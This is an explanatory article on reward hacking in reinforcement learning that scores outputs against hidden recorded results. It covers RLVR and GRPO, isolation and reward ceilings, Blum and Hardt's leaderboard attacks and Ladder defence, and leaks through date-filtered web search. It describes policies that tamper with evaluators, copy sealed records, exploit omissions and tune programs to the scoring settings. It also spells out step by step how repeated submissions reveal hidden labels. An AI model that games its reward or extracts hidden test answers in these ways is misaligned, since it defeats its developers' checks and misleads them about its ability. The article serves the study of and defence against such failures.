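# Reward hacking when the reward is computed from recorded results hidden from the policy

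## How a reward from hidden results works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a scoring program gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

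Many tasks can be scored against a result that somebody already holds, such as the answer to a forecasting question that has since resolved, a set of software tests, a laboratory measurement or the outcome of a medical treatment. Developers can keep this result from the model while it works, then use it to compute a hidden-outcome reward. Part of the appeal is lower cost. In *PertMind*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict how drugs change gene activity in cells. They argue that expert-written explanations are expensive and hard to produce for every combination of drug, gene and cell, whereas an existing atlas of roughly 100 million single-cell profiles can be used to score predictions automatically.

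A reward can rise for reasons unrelated to the task. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that fails to achieve the designers' goal or harms it. Hiding the recorded results from the policy prevents some forms of reward hacking but not others.

### One training step

In each training step, the training program draws an input *x* and its record *z*, the stored result used to compute the reward. It passes only *x* to the policy, which is the model being trained. The policy assigns a probability to each possible output given *x* and samples an output *y*. The evaluator, a program or model, compares *y* with *z* and returns a reward S(*y*, *z*). The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output probabilities.

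Over many steps this pushes up the average of S(*y*, *z*) across the dataset. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes the objective for language models in just this form: the output depends on the question alone, and the reference answer enters only through the reward. In the simplest algorithm, the change in the weights is proportional to

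S(*y*, *z*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gave to *y*, and ∇ marks the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability fastest. The record appears in the first factor and nowhere in the second. The policy never reads *z*, yet *z* determines how far its weights move.

Suppose the policy must call a compound "active" or "inactive" and earns 1 for matching the record and 0 otherwise. A single reward then reveals the label, since a 0 for "active" means that the record holds "inactive". If the same compound appears often enough in training, the policy will learn to give the recorded answer almost every time, even though the answer was never in its input. It may have learned some chemistry or only that compound's label, and its reward on that compound is the same either way. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based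 Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, met this problem when they trained a model on resolved forecasting questions. They showed it each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model in effect learned the future it was supposed to predict.

### Three forms of the design

In the most direct form, the policy predicts the recorded result itself. Wu and colleagues give their model a cell line, a drug and a gene, and ask whether the gene's activity goes up, goes down or shows no reliable change. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, with further rewards for predictions about groups of related genes and for correct formatting. The label is calculated from the measurements, so even this record reflects choices about how to summarize the biology. For instance, "up" requires a statistically significant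 increase of roughly 1.5-fold or more, and the researchers drop ambiguous cases.

Turtel and colleagues use the same form of reward for predictions of real-world events. Their model states a probability *p* that an event will happen, and the reward is −(*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 therefore earns −0.04 when the event occurs and −0.64 when it does not. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief.

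A policy can also submit a piece of work that the evaluator checks against hidden tests or labels. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,812 such tasks built from scientific software. Nearly all of them require an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) to repair broken code or rebuild a missing part. The agent edits the code, runs its own experiments and submits the result to a private verifier, which checks whether the numerical output matches reference values within a set tolerance. For repairs, the reward counts only improvement over the broken program. If the broken program already scores 0.6 on the checks and the repaired one scores 0.9, the reward is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.75. The hidden record contains reference values rather than the correct program itself, and many different programs can match those values.

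In the remaining form, the policy chooses an action and the evaluator looks up what happened when somebody took that action in the past. A hospital's files, for example, show which treatment each patient received and what followed. Turtel and colleagues used this kind of lookup to evaluate their finished model, though not to train it. They turned each forecast into a one-share bet on Polymarket, a prediction market where a share pays one dollar if an event happens. If the market price was 60 cents and the model's probability was higher, the simulated trader bought at 61 cents (the extra cent stood in for fees) and would either gain 39 cents or lose 61. Once a question resolves, the results of both sides of the bet are known, so the evaluator could have scored either choice. The market record therefore has complete coverage, meaning that it contains results for all the actions the policy might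 choose. The hospital's files have only partial coverage because they don't show what would have happened under the treatments a patient didn't receive.

### A worked example with 1,000 compounds

An evaluator has laboratory test (assay) results for 1,000 chemical compounds. In the assay, 100 were active against a disease target and 900 were inactive. The policy receives descriptions of the compounds but not their results.

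In the prediction version, the policy receives one compound and outputs either a label, "active" or "inactive", or a probability of activity. The evaluator compares this output with the assay result. In the choice version, the policy receives the whole list and names the compound that a laboratory should test next. The evaluator looks up that compound and gives a reward of 1 if the assay found it active. All 1,000 compounds have already been tested, so every choice has a recorded result.

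The same table of results can be used for two different tasks, prediction and choice. In the prediction version, a policy that always answers "inactive" matches the record in 90% of cases without any knowledge of chemistry. In the choice version, a policy that picks compounds at random earns a reward only 10% of the time. However, unless the rules forbid repeats, a policy in the choice version can earn full reward by naming the same active compound at every step.

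### RLVR and GRPO

Most current work of this kind on language models is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the term. Developers had commonly scored outputs with a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer to a math problem earned a reward of 10 and any other answer earned 0, minus a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting point.

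Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such a reward to train a model in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They scored final answers against known solutions and programs against predefined test cases, added an equally weighted reward for format, and left the reasoning before the answer unscored. Over training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

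The algorithm behind that result was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward of 1 means little until one knows whether 1 is usual for that question. Earlier methods trained another large network to estimate the usual reward. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses their average as the standard of comparison. Each output receives an advantage,

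A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and the update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the question teaches the policy nothing. Nothing in the calculation depends on how an output came by its reward. An accepted error, meaning an output that the evaluator rewards although it fails the intended goal, gets the same +1.73 as an honest solution beside it.

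Mathematics is also an easier case than the compounds because the question determines the correct answer, so a perfect reasoner could always earn full reward. An assay reading or a world event depends partly on chance, so good reasoning will sometimes score badly.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They take two reward functions, which one can read as the reward in use and the true goal, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average return of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

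J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, π′ scores higher than π under the reward but lower under the goal. In the paper's example, a robot's owner wants three rooms clean and values them equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among policies that just pick a set of rooms, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless.

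The compounds are another example. Suppose the reward is the share of correct labels and the goal is to find active compounds. Policy A labels every compound inactive. Policy B labels 200 compounds active, 80 of which are active.

| | Correct labels (of 1,000) | Reward | Active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 900 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Policy B | 80 + 780 = 860 | 0.86 | 80 |

Training that moves from B to A raises the reward and loses every useful discovery.

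Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is nearly universal. Across all policies that choose their actions probabilistically, as language models do, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof covers finite decision problems. It shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not whether training will ever move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking.

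Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) address that second question in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They write *p* for the probability that the evaluator accepts an output and *q* for the share of accepted outputs that are errors, so the probability of a correct output is *p*(1 − *q*). The reward depends only on *p*. If *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.60 during training while *q* rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the reward increases by a fifth but the probability of a correct output falls from 0.45 to 0.42. Moya and colleagues show that training produces such a reversal exactly when, at some point, the growing share of errors lowers the probability of a correct output by more than rising acceptance increases it. They also observed the pattern in an experiment with a language model. Their analysis assumes that the evaluator never rejects a correct output. A noisy assay would violate that assumption, because it marks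 some active compounds as inactive and so penalises correct predictions.

### Four different failures

A high reward and a disappointing policy can go together for several reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

Tampering means the policy interferes with the process that produces the reward. A policy with access to the evaluator's files might edit the table of assay results, or rewrite the scoring program so that it always returns 1. The reward then no longer measures whether the policy's output matches the original record.

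A policy can obtain the record without altering the evaluator. If the 1,000 results are also in a published spreadsheet and the policy can search the web, it can copy them. The evaluator still scores every match correctly, but the policy has predicted nothing. This violates isolation, the condition that the policy's output carries no information about the record beyond what the legitimate input provides.

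A policy can also exploit what the reward omits, even when the evaluator is intact and the record is secret. Policy A above does this in the prediction version. In the choice version, a policy might name only compounds very similar to a well-known drug. These are active in the assay, but they are of no use to the chemists, who wanted something new.

Misgeneralisation means the policy has learned a rule that earns reward in training but leads it to pursue something other than the goal in new conditions. For example, if nearly all the active compounds in the table contain chlorine, the policy may learn to look for chlorine. Its answers in training are correct and serve the goal. The fault appears only when the policy is given a new collection of compounds in which chlorine doesn't predict activity.

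Other classifications differ. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual contrast between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour. Dharna and colleagues separate gaming the training signal from breaking the intended limits of the environment, but describe their categories as somewhat overlapping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by where they act, into four levels that escalate towards active manipulation of the environment. The division into tampering, copying, omission and misgeneralisation is more useful for hidden results because secrecy affects each very differently. For example, hiding the record does not stop a policy from calling everything inactive.

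Sources also disagree about whether the model or its designer is at fault when the model exploits an omission. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in RLVR, attributes the fault to the objective, because the model optimises exactly what its designers asked for and they asked for the wrong thing. The paper contrasts this with scheming, in which a model pursues aims at odds with its designers' intent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, agrees that a policy optimises the reward as implemented, but it defines reward hacking as an agent exploiting a loophole instead of solving the intended task, which places the fault with the agent.

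Moya and colleagues cite a case in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After RLVR training, the models often just listed the label of each example, and the verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels. One reason to blame the designer is that nothing in the reward favoured a rule over a list, and the obvious fix is a better check. But the task was to give a rule, so the policy had the designers' intention in its input and learned to disregard it during training. The case for blaming the designer alone is strongest when the input doesn't state the goal, as with a bare list of compounds, and it weakens as the instructions become more explicit.

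## What hiding the results guarantees

Designers hide the recorded results so that the policy cannot copy them. When the hiding works, it puts a mathematical limit on the reward any policy can earn, even if the results are wrong or the reward is poorly chosen. Training weakens this limit because each reward carries information about the result used to compute it.

### Isolation and the reward ceiling

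Let X be the input, Y the policy's output and Z the record, with small letters for particular values. Isolation holds when

P(*y* | *x*, *z*) = P(*y* | *x*)

for all values of *x*, *y* and *z*. Statisticians call this conditional independence of Y and Z given X. In the compound example it means that, among compounds with the same description, the policy answers "active" no more often for those the assay found active than for the rest.

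The limit on reward follows in two steps. For a given input *x*, the expected reward averages S over every combination of output and record:

E[S(Y, Z) | *x*] = Σ_y Σ_z P(*z* | *x*) P(*y* | *x*, *z*) S(*y*, *z*)

Under isolation, P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is simply π(*y* | *x*). This factor does not involve *z*, so one can sum over *z* first:

E[S(Y, Z) | *x*] = Σ_y π(*y* | *x*) E[S(*y*, Z) | *x*] ≤ max_y E[S(*y*, Z) | *x*]

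The middle expression is a weighted average of the expected scores of the possible outputs. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on the reward. The bound would be higher for a policy that could read the record, since it could choose the best output after seeing *z*.

Suppose the policy receives no descriptions and knows only that 10% of the compounds are active. Answering "active" has an expected reward of 0.10 and answering "inactive" has 0.90, so the policy gets the highest possible expected reward, 0.90, by always answering "inactive". A policy that answers "active" at random 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82.

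While isolation holds, reward can rise only if the policy shifts towards outputs with higher expected scores. Those outputs may score well because they make better use of *x*, as the designers want, or because of some feature of S. For example, a careless evaluator might check whether the recorded label appears anywhere in the output. The word "inactive" contains the letters of "active", so a policy that always writes "inactive" earns full reward on all 1,000 compounds, even though isolation is intact. The ceiling for this evaluator is 1 instead of 0.90.

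Better information doesn't always raise the ceiling. Suppose a chemical feature picks out 200 compounds, 80 of them active, and leaves 20 active ones among the other 800. "Inactive" is still the best guess for every compound, because it is right for 60% of the 200, so the best possible accuracy stays at 0.90. If the policy instead states probabilities and the evaluator uses the negative Brier score, the same feature raises the ceiling from −0.09, for a forecast of 0.1 on every compound, to about −0.068, for forecasts of 0.4 and 0.025 in the two groups.

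A reward well above the ceiling is evidence of a leak. With no descriptions and 1,000 fresh compounds, chance typically moves the accuracy of a constant answer by about one percentage point, so a score of 95% would be very hard to explain without a leak. But nobody knows the ceiling for most real tasks, because calculating it requires the true probability of each result given the input. In mathematics the ceiling is 1, so even a perfect score is possible without a leak.

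Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a language model in environments where the ceiling may lie below the top of the scale. Their program draws the parameters of a planning problem, such as how much stock a shop should order, and solves it with full knowledge of them. The language model then has to act without seeing the parameters or the solution, and learns what it can through queries. Its reward, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, is

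(*u* − *u*₀) / (*u*\* − *u*₀)

where *u* is the value it achieved, *u*₀ is the value of a fixed default policy and *u*\* is the best value attainable with full information. Training raised the average score across five families of problems from 0.204 to 0.815. As Shen and colleagues point out, a policy with partial information may be unable to reach *u*\*, so one cannot read the remaining 0.185 as error that more training would remove. The legitimate input also grows during each episode here, since the answer to every permitted query becomes part of it.

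### Swapping the sealed results

Isolation can also be defined causally, as Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) do in *Eureka* for a system of AI agents that does scientific research. They wanted, among other things, a way to test whether such a system can arrive at a historical discovery without help from the known answer. Their condition compares two imagined worlds that differ only in the sealed result. The system's rule for choosing actions must not take that result as an input, and given the same history and action, the system's next observation must have the same probabilities in both worlds.

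Wong and colleagues prove that the whole log of the work, up to the moment the system freezes its answer, then has the same probability distribution in both worlds. They prove this by induction. The logs start alike, and if they have the same distribution through step *n*, the same rule and observation probabilities give them the same distribution through step *n* + 1. If developers also fix every source of randomness, the two logs are identical.

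Developers can run this as a test. For the compounds it would go as follows.

1. Freeze the policy's weights, instructions, tools and random seeds.
2. Put the real assay table in the evaluator, run the policy, and save everything up to submission, including tool calls and what they returned.
3. Replace the table with one in which a different 100 compounds are active, and run the policy again.
4. Compute a hash of each log, a short code that changes if any character changes, and compare the two.

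If the hashes differ, information about the sealed table may have reached the policy. Small numerical differences between runs on parallel hardware can also change a language model's output, so developers may have to compare many runs with each table instead of just one.

Matching hashes are weaker evidence, because the theorem assumes that the result differs everywhere it appears, while the test changes only the evaluator's copy. If a web page also lists the assay results, the policy can find the same page in both runs and produce the same log. Wong and colleagues warn that isolating the evaluator's files is not enough when a search tool can return pages that reveal the answer. The test also misses results that the policy read in its original training text. The policy's outputs then match the record more often than the descriptions justify, but swapping the table does not change those outputs.

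They also separate isolation while the system runs from isolation while people design it. If the designers used the sealed results to choose the system, it can pass the swap test and still depend on those results. Reinforcement learning on recorded results does this by design, because the training algorithm uses the record to set the weights. A policy that has memorised all 1,000 labels would pass the swap test on those same compounds, because the table is changed only after training. To detect the memorising, developers would have to change the table before training and train a second policy. A cheaper and stronger check is to freeze the policy before assaying new compounds, so that nobody could have used the results to design or train it.

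### What isolation leaves open

The ceiling limits how well a policy can score against the record, whether or not the record is correct. If a compound interferes with the assay's detector and produces a false signal, the record marks it active. A policy then earns reward for predicting the false signal, and isolation does not change that.

Hiding the results cannot make the score match the goal, as the example of the policy that calls everything inactive shows. It also cannot supply missing results. If the laboratory had tested only 600 of the 1,000 compounds, the evaluator would need a rule for the other 400. Giving untested compounds a reward of 0 would teach the policy to prefer the kinds of compound that chemists had already chosen to test.

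Finally, S depends only on the output and the record, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful argument for the same answer. Scoring the reasoning would require a separate judgement. Readers of the training logs alone also cannot tell which rewarded outputs were wrong.

### How rewards disclose the record

Suppose the policy forecasts a 0.7 probability that a compound is active. Under the negative Brier score, it earns −0.09 if the compound is active and −0.49 if it is not. Anyone who knows the forecast and the reward can therefore work out the result. Only a forecast of exactly 0.5 hides the result, because the reward is then −0.25 either way.

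The policy need not read the reward for this information to reach it. Take the simplest case, in which the policy answers "active" with probability *p* and a single adjustable number θ sets that probability through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The reward is 1 for a match. Raising θ makes "active" more probable, and the basic update from the training step pushes θ by reward × (1 − *p*) after the answer "active" and by reward × (−*p*) after "inactive". Averaged over the policy's answers, the push is

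+*p*(1 − *p*) if the record holds "active", and −*p*(1 − *p*) if it holds "inactive".

The two updates are equal in size, and their direction depends only on the recorded result. This is how a policy memorises a compound's label through repetition, regardless of which label the description supports.

A language model shares its weights across all compounds, so what it learns from one also affects the others. Some of this transfer is the generalisation the designers want. But once the training program has used a compound's result, the weights depend on that result. The next time the compound appears, isolation fails and the ceiling no longer applies to it.

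When a compound first comes up in training, the policy's weights do not yet depend on its result. The average reward on first encounters is therefore a fairer measure of predictive skill than the average over later passes, provided that earlier items did not reveal the answer, as one forecasting question about an election can reveal the answer to another.

### The leaderboard attack

Scores can reveal a record even when each one summarises a thousand results. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine learning competitions such as those on Kaggle. Participants submit predicted labels for a set of test cases, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. The organisers keep the true labels secret, but participants can submit repeatedly and use each score to plan the next attempt.

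Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits *k* lists of random labels and keeps those that are right at least half the time. For each test case, the attacker then takes the majority vote of the kept lists. Each kept list is slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote's accuracy on those labels exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of labels.

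A stronger variant flips every label in the losing lists instead of discarding them. With 1,000 compounds, half of them active, a random submission gets 500 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.8, and its average distance from 500 is about 12.6. After flipping, submissions are therefore right on about 51.26% of the labels on average. With 100 random submissions, each compound gets an average of 51.26 correct votes, with a standard deviation of about 5. That average is about 0.25 standard deviations (1.26/5) above a tie, so the majority is right with a probability of about 0.60.

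In general, the expected accuracy is Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It reaches about 71% after 500 submissions and 79% after 1,000. Blum and Hardt's original version, which discards half the lists, would reach about 57% after 100. The combined submission contains no knowledge of chemistry, so it would be right half the time on new compounds.

For this calculation, the attacker only needs to know whether each submission scored above or below half, so rounding the scores gives little protection unless the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt show that the attack works whenever the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√*n*, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 labels. Kaggle's rounding, to 0.00001, was much finer than that.

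On the original table, with only 100 active compounds, 60% would be a poor result, because labeling every compound "inactive" is right 90% of the time. A better attack starts from those labels and changes one at a time. Accuracy rises from 0.900 to 0.901 if the compound is active and falls to 0.899 if it isn't, so each submission reveals one result with certainty.

If the scores are precise enough, a single submission can reveal all the hidden results. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved this for log-loss, another common score for probability forecasts, in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021). The same method works with the Brier score. Suppose an attacker forecasts 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 for three compounds and learns only the total score. The total is lowest when all three compounds are inactive. An active result adds 0.5 to that baseline for the first compound,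 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third. Every combination of results gives a different total, so the attacker can work out which compounds are active. For example, a total 0.625 above the baseline means that the first and third are active and the second is not.

For 1,000 compounds this would take hundreds of digits of precision, which ordinary software doesn't report, but Aggarwal and colleagues also give attacks that work with limited precision. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), by the same researchers, extends the result to a broad class of scores and shows that single-query attacks can succeed even when the organiser adds noise.

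### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits how often a participant learns anything new. It stores the participant's lowest error rate so far. If a new submission beats that rate by more than a set margin η, the Ladder announces the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η, and stores it. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so the participant learns only that the submission did not improve by the margin and can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse.

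This works because the attacker's choices can depend on the hidden labels only through the announcements. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by at least η only about 1/η times, which limits the number of possible announcement histories. Each history leads to one next submission, so the number of possible submissions is also limited. With enough labels, it is unlikely that any of them scores far above its true quality. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error stays within the order of (log(*k*)/*n*)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's error can be on the order of √(*k*/*n*). They also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*).

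One version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically from the variation in the difference between the new submission and the best one. For random submissions on 1,000 balanced labels, that margin is about 2.2 percentage points. If the best score is 50%, about 8% of random submissions will beat it by enough. After one does, the best score is at least 52.2%, and the next success requires at least 54.5%. Only about 0.2% of random submissions reach that score, so the attack soon stops getting announcements it can exploit.

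In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, this version of the Ladder had an error no larger than the best of many random submissions would be expected to gain by luck. Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to work better against the Ladder. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and obtained nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, so the protection did little harm to honest participants.

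The guarantee applies to one stream of submissions. A participant with many accounts can combine the announcements each one receives. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Many copies of an AI agent working in parallel would pose the same problem if they shared their scores.

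### Scores shown to the agent and scores used for training

A reward discloses the recorded results in different ways depending on how the developer uses it. The developer can update the policy's weights with the reward without showing it to the policy, or can let the policy see the reward during an episode and try again.

If the policy sees the reward, the reward becomes part of the input to its next attempt. A policy that answers "active", receives 0 and may answer again can reply "inactive" and be right every time. If training counts only the final answer, it will reinforce this habit of guessing and correcting, which works equally well on compounds the policy has never seen, where memorised labels are of no use.

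The harm from showing scores depends on how many results they are computed from. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents improve machine learning models on eight datasets, with validation sets of 5,000 examples or more. After each attempt, the agents saw a validation score but could not inspect the validation examples. Performance on a separate holdout set improved about as much as the validation scores. In a second condition, Bertran and colleagues replaced the score with one bit indicating whether the agent had beaten its best model so far. The agents did as well or slightly better with the single bit than with the full score on all eight datasets.

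The one-bit version also comes with a guarantee. With 50 attempts and at most 7 improvements, about 14 million possible sequences of feedback end in a seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation examples, we can be 95% confident that the measured accuracy of every best model along the way is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints in that test, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

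In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) found that models tuned programs to the settings used for scoring, even without any such instruction. Three language models wrote programs for graphics chips in a loop that kept a new program only if it scored better than the last on a few measured settings. Gallego then ran each final program on a setting not used in the search. Of 53 programs that had improved on the measured settings, 16 failed to improve on the new one. Two failed because the hardware left no room for improvement. In nine others, the model had tuned the program to the measured settings at the expense of the rest. One program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings and 0.90 times as fast on the new one.

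The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A score can be inflated more when there is more feedback and less when there are more test cases, and Gallego's loop returned detailed feedback on only a handful of settings. He calculates that ten rounds with three settings would give no useful guarantee even at one bit per round. A margin of error of a tenth of the score's range would require about 530 settings with one-bit feedback and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback. The programs in his experiment could also read which setting they were running on, so the 16 failures do not measure disclosure through scores alone.

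Gallego also proves that one-bit answers can be enough to inflate a score if the attacker can choose which two candidates to compare. The Ladder is safer because it compares each candidate with the best so far and seldom reports an improvement.

The Ladder cannot easily protect the training reward. An algorithm such as GRPO needs a score for every output in a group, including the bad ones, and the Ladder would report only the rare improvements, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Designers can instead use fresh items and keep some records out of the weight updates.

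Those reserved records lose their independence if developers use them to choose between versions of the policy. Selecting for the highest score will pick an attempt that exploits the test if there is one, even if the agent that produced it never saw the score. *The Little Scientist* (2026) gives an example in which the agents received no feedback. The researchers collected many independent attempts at a genomics task, scored them on a small proxy test, and selected the one with the best score. In one collection, the selected attempt did badly on the full benchmark, and selecting from larger samples gave worse attempts on average. In another collection, which had no defective attempts of this kind, selecting from larger samples helped.

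*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a compromise for a system that repeatedly revises an AI agent. The controlling program splits the test cases into training and reserved sets once, at the start. The agents that write the revisions never see the reserved cases, and the program uses only the overall pass rate on them, to detect overfitting and not as a target. In the largest trial, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 reserved ones. The paper presents the similar gains as evidence that the improvement was general. But a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, which is weak evidence for that claim.

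## How the results reach the policy by other routes

The evaluator seldom holds the only copy of a result. Newspapers report who won an election, and a patient's file contains signs of how the illness ended. A policy that finds such a copy or trace doesn't need to infer the result from its scores, so limiting what the scores reveal, as the Ladder does, does not prevent this kind of reward hacking.

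### Memory, search and the question itself

Developers usually train and test forecasting models on questions that have already resolved, because new ones can take months or years to resolve. They give each question a cutoff date and ask the policy to forecast as if that date were today. Researchers call this backtesting or retrospective forecasting. It measures forecasting only if no information from after the cutoff reaches the policy.

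The policy's weights may already contain information about the outcome, because the text used to pretrain the model before reinforcement learning may include reports of it. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that the answer can be inferred from this text even if the question does not appear in it. For example, news that a country has entered a recession is enough to answer a question about whether it would.

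Reinforcement learning then rewards the recall, because forecasts based on a remembered outcome tend to score better than those reasoned from older evidence. Telling a model to ignore known outcomes does not reliably restore its earlier state of knowledge, according to research cited in *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

A policy with a search tool can also find the outcome on the web. Developers often restrict the search to pages dated before the cutoff to prevent this, but the restriction works much less well than one might expect.

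The question can reveal the answer too. Ma and colleagues warn that its wording, or the order of the answer options, may presuppose what happened. Recorded dates can also be unreliable for keeping results out of a search. One of Ma and colleagues' 300 questions concerned a race in Monaco, and a report of the race was dated the last day the search was allowed to cover.

The choice of questions can have the same effect. Suppose somebody builds a dataset of resolved questions in October 2026 and includes "Will this happen before 2030?" That question can have resolved by then only if the event has happened or become impossible. A policy could learn to answer "yes" to questions with distant deadlines without knowing anything about the events.

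The isolation condition does not detect leaks of this kind, because it counts everything in the question as legitimate input. Designers have to decide what belongs in the question. In the compound example, somebody might write the descriptions after the assay and include brand names, which companies give only to compounds that have already proved useful.

### An audit of date-filtered search

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often a search engine's date filter lets later information through. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google with the filter set to the day each question opened and got 38,879 pages, about 100 per question.

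A language model then compared each page with the question and its answer, and rated the leakage from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 meant that the page contained later information that strongly suggested the answer, and 4 meant that it revealed the answer directly. A third of the pages contained some information from after the cutoff. For 71% of the questions, at least one page received a 3 or a 4, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Both figures were higher for DuckDuckGo, at 81% and 55% of 389 questions.

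These percentages depend on how accurately the model rated the pages. Two people also labelled 134 of the pages, and the model matched their exact rating 76% of the time (counting 0 and 1 as the same). If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one in every 500 clean pages, it would flag about 18% of questions whose 100 pages were all clean. The true share of questions with a revealed answer could therefore be somewhat below 41%.

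El Lahib and colleagues also tested whether the leaks changed forecasts. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the forecasting model's training data ended, and chose only questions for which the search had returned a page that revealed the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Pages rated 3 or 4 | 0.108 |
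| Only pages rated 4 | 0.129 |

Forecasting 0.5 on every question would score 0.25, so the clean pages barely helped. The leaky pages cut the error by more than half (the paper's abstract gives the lower score as 0.10). Because every question in this test had a severe leak, the drop doesn't show how much leaks would improve the average score on all 393 questions. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

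Later information got past the filter in four ways. One was through old pages that publishers had since updated. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but was updated through 2023.

In other cases, an old article appeared on a page with newer content. The same search returned an article from 2016 with a box of related stories, one of which reported a missile launch in December 2023.

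The date printed on a page can also be wrong. One page gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about whether the alliance would gain a member before 2024. Developers who check these dates as a second safeguard would have let this page through.

Finally, the policy can infer a result from a page that doesn't mention an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025. It listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had occurred. El Lahib and colleagues never rated such pages above 3, because a missing entry is weaker evidence than a report.

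About 46% of the pages for questions with cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for questions with cutoffs in 2025. Publishers have had longer to update the pages for older questions, so developers who add old questions to enlarge a training set also add more leaks.

### Filtering the retrieved pages

A leaked fact can come from search or from memory. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) separated the two sources by using 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models they tested. The models could not have memorised these outcomes, so any leaked facts had to come from search.

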